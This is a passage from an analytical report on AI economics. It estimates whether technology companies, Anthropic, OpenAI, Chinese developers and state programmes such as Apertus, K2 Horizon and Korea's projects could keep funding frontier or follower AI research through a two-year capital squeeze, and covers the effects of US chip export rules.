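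Meta has no comparable cloud business to cut. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI put its split between frontier AI and recommendation systems at about even in mid-2025, and Meta has since shifted towards frontier AI. Half of its third-quarter capital spending would be $17.5 billion, a little over half of its operating cash flow for the quarter. Meta can afford that, but it has less room for unexpected costs. In October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, equal to three quarters of that cash flow. Meta plans to appeal.

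Contracts make cuts harder than these sums suggest. Alphabet lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and AWS has $578 billion of orders still to deliver. A company that stopped building would break contracts with suppliers and customers and lose the income those customers had agreed to pay, so it would probably slow down over a year or two instead. Even so, $20 billion for research is less than a tenth of the $220 billion Amazon plans in capital spending for 2026. That plan also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

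Following the frontier is a minor expense for any of the four companies. Staying six months behind, without the savings from copying, costs up to $5.3 billion in the first year and $18 billion over two years. Meta's businesses bring in that much in about seven weeks.

### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and SpaceX

China's large technology companies also pay for AI mainly with income from outside AI. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

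ByteDance has the most to spend. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it was heading for a yearly profit of about $50 billion, and the Financial Times reported that it planned about $23 billion of capital spending for 2026. Two years of profit at that level would exceed the $68 billion that a leader's programme costs. Tencent, which earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, had free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2025. Two years at that rate would bring in $66 billion, about $2 billion less than a leader's programme costs.

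Alibaba's free cash flow was already negative by 21.8 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) in the same quarter, partly because it was spending heavily on rapid delivery of shopping and meals. It held more than 500 billion yuan in cash and investments it could sell quickly. That could fund a follower's programme for years, but a leader's programme would use up most of it.

SpaceX took on the costs of Musk's AI work when it bought xAI. Reuters reported in January 2026 that SpaceX had earned about $8 billion in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation. Those earnings, from rockets and satellites, would not have covered xAI's spending, which Bloomberg put at $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, a rate of more than $10 billion a year.

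SpaceX then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the rent at up to $15 billion a year. With that income and its 2025 earnings, SpaceX would have about $46 billion over two years, before paying for new rockets or satellites. That is enough for a follower but well short of $68 billion. The deal also leaves less computing power for SpaceX's own models. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held more than half of the computing power at the two sites, and SpaceX will need its expansion of Colossus 2 to replace it.

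### Whether Anthropic could live on its sales

Unlike the companies above, Anthropic has no older business to pay for its research. Its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing. The company also recorded a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations, but paid no cash for it that quarter.

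Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Its operating cash flow was also positive, at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from minus $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $3.9 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter.

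Anthropic's sales already pay for its research at the scale it had reached by September. If it had kept its computing, staff and sales at that level, it would have taken in more cash than it spent. If money became tight, its employees might insist on cash instead of shares, which made up $1.1 billion of their pay in the quarter, but paying that amount in cash would still leave a surplus of about $1.4 billion.

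In 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on training and, by Epoch AI's estimate, $2.7 billion on serving customers. The table compares revenue with all spending on computing, including research.

| Company and period | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion | $0.77 |
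| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic cannot simply freeze its spending, though. Of the $895.4 billion it has committed to pay, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate ($68 billion). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing.

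Anthropic's cash costs other than computing were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. If the $70 billion covers all of its computing, it would spend $88 billion in the first year. With revenue steady at $68 billion a year and no new money from investors or lenders, it would run $20 billion short. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It would then have $111 billion left after the first year, and with another year's revenue it could meet commitments of up to about $160 billion in the second.

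Anthropic therefore probably passes the two-year test, but only because it raised so much before the squeeze began. Beyond two years, it needs either much higher sales or easier terms from its suppliers. Sales could also be lower than expected. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Followers that sell similar models more cheaply would push prices down further.

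Stopping expansion would also weaken Anthropic's lead if its rivals kept expanding. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which needs a great deal of computing. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon and SpaceX, so a shortage of capital at those companies could delay its new capacity even if Anthropic itself had plenty of cash.

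OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in its latest known yearly accounts. In 2025 it lost $20.92 billion from operations on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors treat as reported rather than filed. To break even on that revenue, it would have had to cut its costs by more than 60%. Almost half of its costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and a major shareholder. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and its revenue would need to almost quadruple to cover that alone. Anthropic's revenue grew far more than that in a year, so OpenAI's 2025 position may no longer hold.

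### Rich companies that still trail

Meta and Amazon could both pay for a leader's programme, but neither has a leading model. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). In November Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, may do better.

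Muse Wonder, with a gap of 21 points, was probably more than three months behind the leader by early December. Points do not convert directly into days, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind at that time and trailed by only 11 or 12 points on a version of the same index. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days behind. Meta's capital spending in a single quarter was more than six times what Moonshot raised from investors in May and July combined.

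One explanation for the gap is that Meta restarted late. Its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, but Meta did not turn decisively towards frontier AI until late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Zuckerberg then offered leading researchers very large pay packages. If this explanation is right, a team about a year old built Muse Wonder, and the gap may close as the team gains experience.

Limited computing power may also help explain why Meta trails OpenAI. At the end of 2025 Meta owned chips equal to about 2.3 million H100s, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. But Meta needed many of them for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, so its AI laboratory probably had less computing power than OpenAI. Computing power cannot explain why Meta also trails Moonshot, which surely had far less.

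Amazon has weaker reasons to lead. Jassy says customers take its new chips almost as fast as it installs them, so AWS gives up rental income on any chip it uses to train Ergo. Amazon also profits from models that outperform its own. It sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and its investments in Anthropic produced a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in one quarter of 2025. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and Amazon may care little which is best if it sells most of them.

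Neither company has said why it trails, so these explanations are partly guesswork. But Google, with earnings of the same order, trains some of the best models, and Moonshot comes closer to the frontier than Meta with a small fraction of the money. In 2025 Meta probably lacked an experienced team and the methods that leading companies keep secret. Large earnings let a company pay for several attempts, which a start-up with one year's cash cannot do.

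The table applies the two-year test, with $20 billion as the first-year cost of a leader's research and about $1 billion as a follower's.

| Company | What it can fund without new outside capital | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A leader's programme | Google Services alone earns several times the cost |
| Microsoft | A leader's programme | Payments to shareholders alone would cover the first year |
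| Amazon | A leader's programme | It could build less for cloud customers |
| Meta | A leader's programme | Advertising covers it, with less to spare |
| ByteDance | Probably a leader's programme | Profit of about $50 billion in 2025 |
| Tencent | A follower's, and barely a leader's | Free cash flow roughly equals the leader's bill |
| Alibaba | A follower's programme | Negative free cash flow, but large reserves |
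| SpaceX | A follower's programme | Relies partly on rent from Anthropic |
| Anthropic | A leader's programme for about two years | Sales cover research, and past fundraising covers commitments |
| OpenAI | Neither at its 2025 scale | Costs were 2.6 times revenue |
| Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai | Neither from earnings | Investors' money pays for their research |

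## States that pay for their own models

A government can pay for AI out of taxes, and the richest could outspend any company. Some governments pay researchers to train a model. Others buy computing capacity for companies and universities to use, or buy shares in private developers. Only governments that pay for the training count as self-funding here, because those that buy capacity or shares usually expect companies to add their own money, which the companies may have to raise from investors.

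A public programme therefore passes the two-year test if the state budget covers its full cost without private money. Several pass easily, mainly because they cost so little. Only programmes that tried to reach the frontier can fairly be judged by their distance from it.

### Switzerland and Germany

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, develop the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025, after training it on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. A grant from CSCS supported the work (*Apertus*, 2025). The project aims to cover many languages and cultures, and to publish its data, code and training methods as well as its weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents such models as an alternative to depending on a few providers.

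Pretraining the first version of Apertus used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the 560 watts per chip that Xu and colleagues assume, that is about 9 million chip-hours, or $18 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a third as many chip-hours. Apertus 1.5, which came out in October 2026, received another 9 million chip-hours, though the main training runs needed only about 2 million. Its larger model trained on 2,048 chips, the same number DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

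Apertus is a long way from the frontier. The smaller model scored 52.2% on MMMU, a test with university-level questions about images, when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored about 56% in late 2023, which puts Apertus about three years behind on this test. The comparison is harsh because the model is small and earlier Apertus models could not handle images. Apertus does much better at what it was built for. Bilingual raters gave its translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, an average of 77%. They gave 3.5% to a European model nearly three times its size and zero to a similar-sized model from the French company Mistral. Romansh has only about 60,000 speakers, so commercial developers have little reason to improve their models' translations into it.

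Germany's Soofi S also serves aims other than staying near the frontier. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a seven-week training run in Munich on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The run took 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.3 million even at $5 per chip-hour. The developers consider training on German soil, under European data-protection rules, part of the model's independence.

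### The Gulf states and China

K2 Horizon has come closer to the frontier than the other public models described here. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded by the Abu Dhabi government, released six models under that name on 3 September 2026. MBZUAI (2026) calls them the largest fully open models in history. Eric Xing, who founded the institute that built them, told Reuters that researchers could retrace their development and reproduce the results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026).

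The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones. That takes about

6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than V3 took. The same sum for all six models gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $15 million to $34 million at $2 per chip-hour and utilisation of 35% to 15%. If research computing cost four to ten times as much as the final runs, as it did at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole bill was between $60 million and $340 million. Staff would add to that.

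K2 Horizon scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at its release, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In January the best closed models, all from late 2025, had scored 48 to 51, and by April GPT-5.5 had reached 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). If the index stayed comparable over those months, K2 Horizon was nine or ten months behind. On a later, harder version of the index it scores 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, compared with about 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. K2 Horizon did better in the institute's own comparison with four other open-weight models, coming first or second on most tests of programming and agent tasks, but it did worse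 on expert-level science.

The Gulf states' public money has produced good open models from time to time, but their lag behind the frontier has varied. Falcon 180B, from another Abu Dhabi state institute, was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023, but GPT-4 was already clearly better. Training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than V3 took a year later. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the university's previous model, which scored only 17 on the index. Much of the region's work is on Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that further training of the finished K2 Horizon models raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain also offers an Arabic model, ALLaM.

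In China, public laboratories trained some of the country's first very large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Private companies have since overtaken these laboratories and now make all the Chinese models within six months of the frontier. But these companies benefited from the public work. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, helped found Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. Public money in China has therefore contributed more to today's best models by training researchers than by paying for the models, although state-backed investors now also own shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot.

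### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea launched a competition in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered, and the government helped them mainly with chips. For the second half of 2026, it promised about 1,000 chips to each of the three remaining teams. An official put the cost of renting them for six months at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, or $89 million in total, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026).

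The teams fell well short of the target. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Upstage's model scored 37 on the Intelligence Index, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31. The 95% target would have been 57 points even against GPT-5.5, which was four months old by then. Z.ai's GLM had scored 32 about a year earlier, when it already trailed the leaders, so the Korean teams were probably well over a year behind.

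The start-up Motif Technologies did better, with 47 points, but the government had just eliminated it. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the evaluation, experts' opinions for 35% and users' opinions for 25%, and officials said Motif's model was less usable than the others. This is a poor way to choose the team most likely to catch up, though it may be a sensible way to choose a model for public services.

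In October the government announced a second, much larger programme. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that it will buy 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of shares, possibly in a new company that brings together the country's best developers. Of this, 3.9 trillion won will provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won will buy training data. The chip budget comes to about $289,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers buildings and several years of running costs. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which themselves trail the frontier.

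If the government's money had to last two years, it would fall within the $2.0 billion to $5.1 billion estimated, from followers' finances, as the cost of staying six months behind the frontier. But participating companies must match the government's investment, so half the planned money could be lost if capital became scarce. The government's half might still be enough if the team can save as much by copying as Chinese followers have.

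### Computing capacity in Europe and India

The European Union's largest plan funds computing capacity rather than a particular model. In July 2026 it invited consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000 if all seven are built.

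The headline budget is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. National and European funds could eventually provide up to €10 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Private investors would supply the other €20 billion or more. The public money is mostly for computing time that governments promise in advance to buy, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. Having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the consortia to borrow, so a shortage of capital would hurt this plan more than any other programme in the table.

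India's programme also mainly buys computing capacity. In March 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it for chips that start-ups and researchers can rent at a discount. One of those start-ups, Sarvam, concentrates on Indian languages. In March 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists among that spring's open-weight releases. The programme's budget is about $250 million a year, less than Z.ai spent on research in six months.

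| Programme | Public money | Chips | Main aim | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | About $18 million of chip time for each version | 2,048 for the largest run | Languages and openness | About three years on one image test |
| K2 Horizon, UAE | $60–340 million of research computing (inferred) | Nvidia H200s for its predecessor | Openness and strong general performance | Nine or ten months |
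| National competition, South Korea | $89 million of chip time for half a year | About 1,000 per team | 95% of the frontier | Probably well over a year |
| Frontier project, South Korea | $3.48 billion in shares | 10,000 | Matching China's open models | Starts in 2027 |
| Gigafactories, EU | About €1 billion firmly committed by the EU | At least 600,000 | Capacity for others | No model of its own |

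### Set against other state spending

Governments routinely pay for projects that cost more than following the AI frontier. The budgets below for each lag behind the frontier are the ones inferred from followers' finances, and the other figures are approximate.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staying a year behind, first year | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| Staying six months behind, first year | $0.6–1.5 billion |
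| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each year | Over $1 billion |
| Staying three months behind, first year | $0.75–2.1 billion |
| Developing South Korea's KF-21 fighter, over about a decade | $6 billion |
| Switzerland's order for 36 F-35 fighters | $6–7 billion |
| A leader's research, first year | $20 billion |
| NASA, each year | $25 billion |

The price of Switzerland's fighter jets would have covered at least two years of staying six months behind the frontier. Dozens of states could afford the first year. But a follower's costs rise quickly, while a fighter programme spreads its cost over a decade or more and CERN's budget changes little from year to year. If a follower's costs start at $1 billion and grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach $33 billion in the fifth year, more than NASA's budget. A finance ministry could reasonably refuse to take on a cost that grows this fast,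 even if it could easily pay for the first year.

### Why states that could pay stay behind

Public budgets move slowly compared with AI. South Korean officials said that Claude Mythos Preview changed the competition when it appeared in April 2026, but the programme they designed in response is not due to start until March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The EU expects its gigafactories to open within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. In November it postponed one of the two application deadlines to February so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

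Such delays directly lengthen the lag. Suppose a government sets a budget today but spends it two years from now, while leaders' spending grows 2.4-fold and costs fall sixfold each year. By the formula for a follower's share, the extra lag is

ln(2.4²) ÷ ln(2.4 × 6) ≈ 0.66 years,

or about eight months. A government that planned to be six months behind would end up more than a year behind without spending any less.

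Public bodies also have to share their resources and justify how they divide them. South Korea split its chips between competing teams, but when officials asked those teams what competing at the frontier would take, the companies said the country needed to pool its resources. In Switzerland, sharing caused problems that a company with its own data centre would be less likely to face. Another project needed the whole supercomputer for about two weeks in the middle of Apertus 1.5's training, so the team had to work at night and at weekends. The team also had to stop collecting images from the web and build better filters, because its program had contacted so many suspicious sites that internet providers blacklisted an address it shared with unrelated research.

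Low pay is harder to fix. Most US federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while Chinese competitors offered some of DeepSeek's researchers packages worth millions of dollars. Universities partly avoid the problem because students and academics accept lower pay for interesting work and the right to publish it. Apertus 1.5, for example, had a core team of 23, mostly at ETH and EPFL. South Korea is considering a separate company, which could pay market salaries and offer shares.

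Few states make advanced AI chips, so most must buy them from foreign suppliers, however large their budgets, and some are subject to American export controls. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the EU's new sites would still run on American chips. The Swiss also needed outside expertise to train the first Apertus model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes help from engineers at Nvidia and the computer maker HPE as essential to the project's success.

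A public laboratory may also have to do without some of the low-cost training methods that keep private followers close to the frontier. The Apertus team trains only on openly available data, excludes material with restrictive licences and respects website owners' objections to crawling, even for pages collected before they objected. A ministry would find it awkward to approve collecting millions of answers from Claude against Anthropic's terms. A state that rules out such copying may need several times Z.ai's budget to stay as close to the frontier as Z.ai does.

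A state that only wants to use good AI can download an open-weight model for free. By Epoch AI's and Raschka's general measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 were only three or four months behind the frontier, closer than any public programme covered in this section has come. A government can then add its own language, as the Jais team did for Arabic, at a fraction of the cost of pretraining.

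Downloading open weights is less attractive to a government that worries about security. South Korea cites national security needs as one reason for its frontier project. The best open weights come mostly from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them or remove skills that a government wants, as Moonshot removed exploit-writing from K3.1 Pro. So far, only a few governments have thought it worth spending billions of dollars to avoid that risk.

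## Would a capital squeeze stop only the largest training runs?

Moonshot raised about $5.5 billion from investors between May and July 2026. It later cancelled a deal worth $150 million, less than 3% of that sum, to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists the cancellation among the effects of tighter American controls. Moonshot's case suggests that the argument's fifth premise, that followers can turn money into chips, staff and models, no longer holds reliably in China.

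### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese developers that could not import Nvidia's best chips used to rent them abroad. Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls, already required a licence for advanced chips meant for companies with a Chinese parent, but Chinese developers could still rent computing from foreign chip owners. A new rule to stop such rentals from getting round the limits on chip exports took effect on 19 November, according to the bureau's announcement (2026).

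Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law. That is roughly 750 H100s, counted across all the sites an operator links into one system. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though American companies there are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

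A follower can do useful experiments on 750 chips, but that is too few to train a large model. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have taken about five months on them, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation would take twelve years.

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that, without overseas computing, the usual six months between its major releases could become a year or longer. If each release still came out 95 days behind the leaders, as Kimi K3 did, Moonshot's average lag would be about six months with a release every six months and about nine months with a release every twelve. On the twelve-month schedule, the lag would reach 15 months just before each new model. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce these figures, while a weaker model at each release would increase them.

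Z.ai has a similar problem. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but missed that date partly because the leaders had become better at blocking distillation. One of The Business Times' sources said the chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger.

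### One more dollar or one more chip

A developer is limited by money if it would spend another dollar on computing at the market price and get a better model. If it already has cash that it cannot turn into computing, another dollar would change little, but another chip would help.

An outside observer can learn the same thing from prices. Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late November (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*), or about $63,000 a year. A B300 server, which usually holds eight chips, cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. That is $425,000 per chip, enough to rent one elsewhere for almost seven years. Nobody would pay so much if they could rent at the ordinary price, so at the margin Chinese buyers are short of chips rather than money.

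The high price also shows that buyers with enough money can partly get around the limit. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. For comparison, the data centres that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. There are also legal routes. Since January 2026 the US government has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case rather than refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must meet strict conditions, including proof that enough chips remain for American buyers.

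China's own chips are also scarce. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, September 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). State-funded projects face the same shortage. The government wants 80% of the chips in its planned national data center grid to be Chinese, which may be more than local factories can produce by 2028 (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

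A developer that is short of chips can still gain something from spending on people. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, which gives research labour an exponent of 0.55, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, compared with 100% for doubling both labour and computing.

Followers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models. The leaders' safeguards against distillation are therefore another limit that money does not easily remove. In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that losing access to American models' outputs would increase the company's lag from between three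 and six months to nine months, The News International reports. Their estimate of the current lag is shorter than CAISI's or the one Liang reportedly gave investors, but the increase of three to six months is still a useful insider's guess at how much distillation helps.

Outside China, money buys chips more readily, but Stan reports that new orders of B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Experience also takes time to gain, as Meta found when it trailed Moonshot despite having both money and chips.

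### Two years without new capital

Suppose no investor or lender gives any AI developer new money for two years, starting in January 2027. Developers keep their cash and income but must still repay existing debts as they fall due. Government budgets and chip rules stay as they are. The table sorts developers by the budgets and the two-year test above.

| Outcome | Developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
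| Research continues unchanged | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Earnings cover a leader's programme |
| Continues unchanged if chips are available | ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek | Enough income or cash for at least a follower's programme |
| Continues unchanged, well behind the frontier | Apertus, K2 Horizon | Public budgets |
| Continues for about two years | Anthropic | Sales, plus money it raised earlier |
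| Continues with a longer lag | Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Cash covers current spending but perhaps not its growth |
| Shrinks or stops | OpenAI at its 2025 scale, the EU's gigafactories, most new start-ups | Costs depend on new outside money |

Z.ai's finances show why a developer can survive the squeeze if it accepts a longer lag behind the frontier. After repaying its bank loans and paying for research in the second half of 2026, Z.ai would start the squeeze with roughly $3.5 billion, mostly from its July share sale. Its planned research budget of $1.5 billion a year would use $3 billion over two years. If the budget had to grow 2.4-fold in the second year, Z.ai would need $5.1 billion, more than it could pay even if it kept its present profit margin on sales.

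If leaders' budgets kept growing 2.4-fold a year and Z.ai's did not, the formula for a follower's share implies that Z.ai would fall almost four months further behind each year. After two years it would be about 14 months behind instead of six. MiniMax is in a similar position and has bonds to repay in 2027. Moonshot might do better because it has raised more, but it is short of chips.

OpenAI's place in the table is the least certain because it rests on accounts for 2025. New start-ups are easier to place. A squeeze would stop most of those without a rich owner, even if they wanted to train only a small model, so a shortage of capital does not affect developers strictly in order of size.

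A capital squeeze might not stop the largest training runs. A final run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under, would cost about $1.6 billion at the H800 prices used earlier. Alphabet's operations bring in that much cash in under four days. The squeeze would stop developers without large earnings from expanding the computing they use for research, and data-centre companies from borrowing to build for them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to slow down, the largest runs would probably move to Google.

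### How much the frontier would slow

Fewer new chips would slow the leaders' training runs and also their search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues model both effects. In their model the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of methods. Its growth rate is

*s* × (growth rate of training computing + growth rate of methods).

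Here *s* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when the product of computing and methods rises by 1%. Better methods come from experiments, which need chips. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of methods = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of experimental computing,

where *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery and *β* how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If all computing grows half as fast, both terms in the first formula halve, and so does the growth rate of the horizon.

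To check whether *s* stays constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value of *s* explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had divided computing between model size and training text. They do not consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

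The effect of a capital squeeze also depends on how much computing capacity would still grow. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips installed in the past year make up 70% of the total, so the total would keep growing even if sales stopped rising. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

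The table combines these rates with Whitfill and colleagues' model. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's research computing grew at nearly the same rate, so the table assumes the two will keep growing together. Except in the last row, it also assumes that the leaders' share of the world's chips stays constant.

| Chip sales during the two years | Leaders' computing after two years | Time for the horizon to double |
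|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 7.1 times as much | 8 months |
| Stay at last year's level | 2.4 times as much | 19 months |
| Fall by a third | 1.9 times as much | 25 months |
| Stay level, but leaders double their share | 4.8 times as much | 11 months |

Debt paid for about a third of capital spending on AI in 2026, so the third row roughly describes a squeeze in which that money disappears and nothing replaces it. The slowdown in the first months would probably be smaller than the model predicts, because developers would still be applying methods discovered before the squeeze to new AI models.

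Its most debatable assumption is that computing for experiments is the only input to better methods. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour as a second input, which weakens the effect of scarce chips if labour keeps growing. They think it plausible that growth in computing and labour would slow together. A squeeze would make companies hire less, and AI agents that do research also need chips. But if those agents learn to get much more out of each experiment, progress could be faster than the table shows.

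### What slower leaders mean for followers

Slower leaders are easier to match because a follower's budget doesn't have to grow as fast. If leaders' computing grows only 2.4-fold over two years, or about 55% a year, a follower with a first-year budget of $1 billion needs about $2.5 billion over the two years to keep pace. It would need $3.4 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At the slower rate, Z.ai could pay for all or nearly all of its planned programme.

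Yet a follower's lag in time could grow while the gap in capability stays the same. Progress that takes the leaders six months when the horizon doubles every seven months would take them about 16 months if it doubled every 19. A follower that kept pace throughout a long slowdown would therefore appear to have slipped from six months behind to 16, although its models would be just as useful compared with the leaders' as before. During a squeeze, tests of what models can do would be a better guide than dates to how far behind a follower is.

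If the leaders slow down, followers will also have less to copy. A follower that relies mainly on distillation would have to pay for more of its own experiments when it could not raise money for them. But leaders that had lost their investors would depend more on sales, so they would find it harder to keep their best models private.

### Who would get the existing chips

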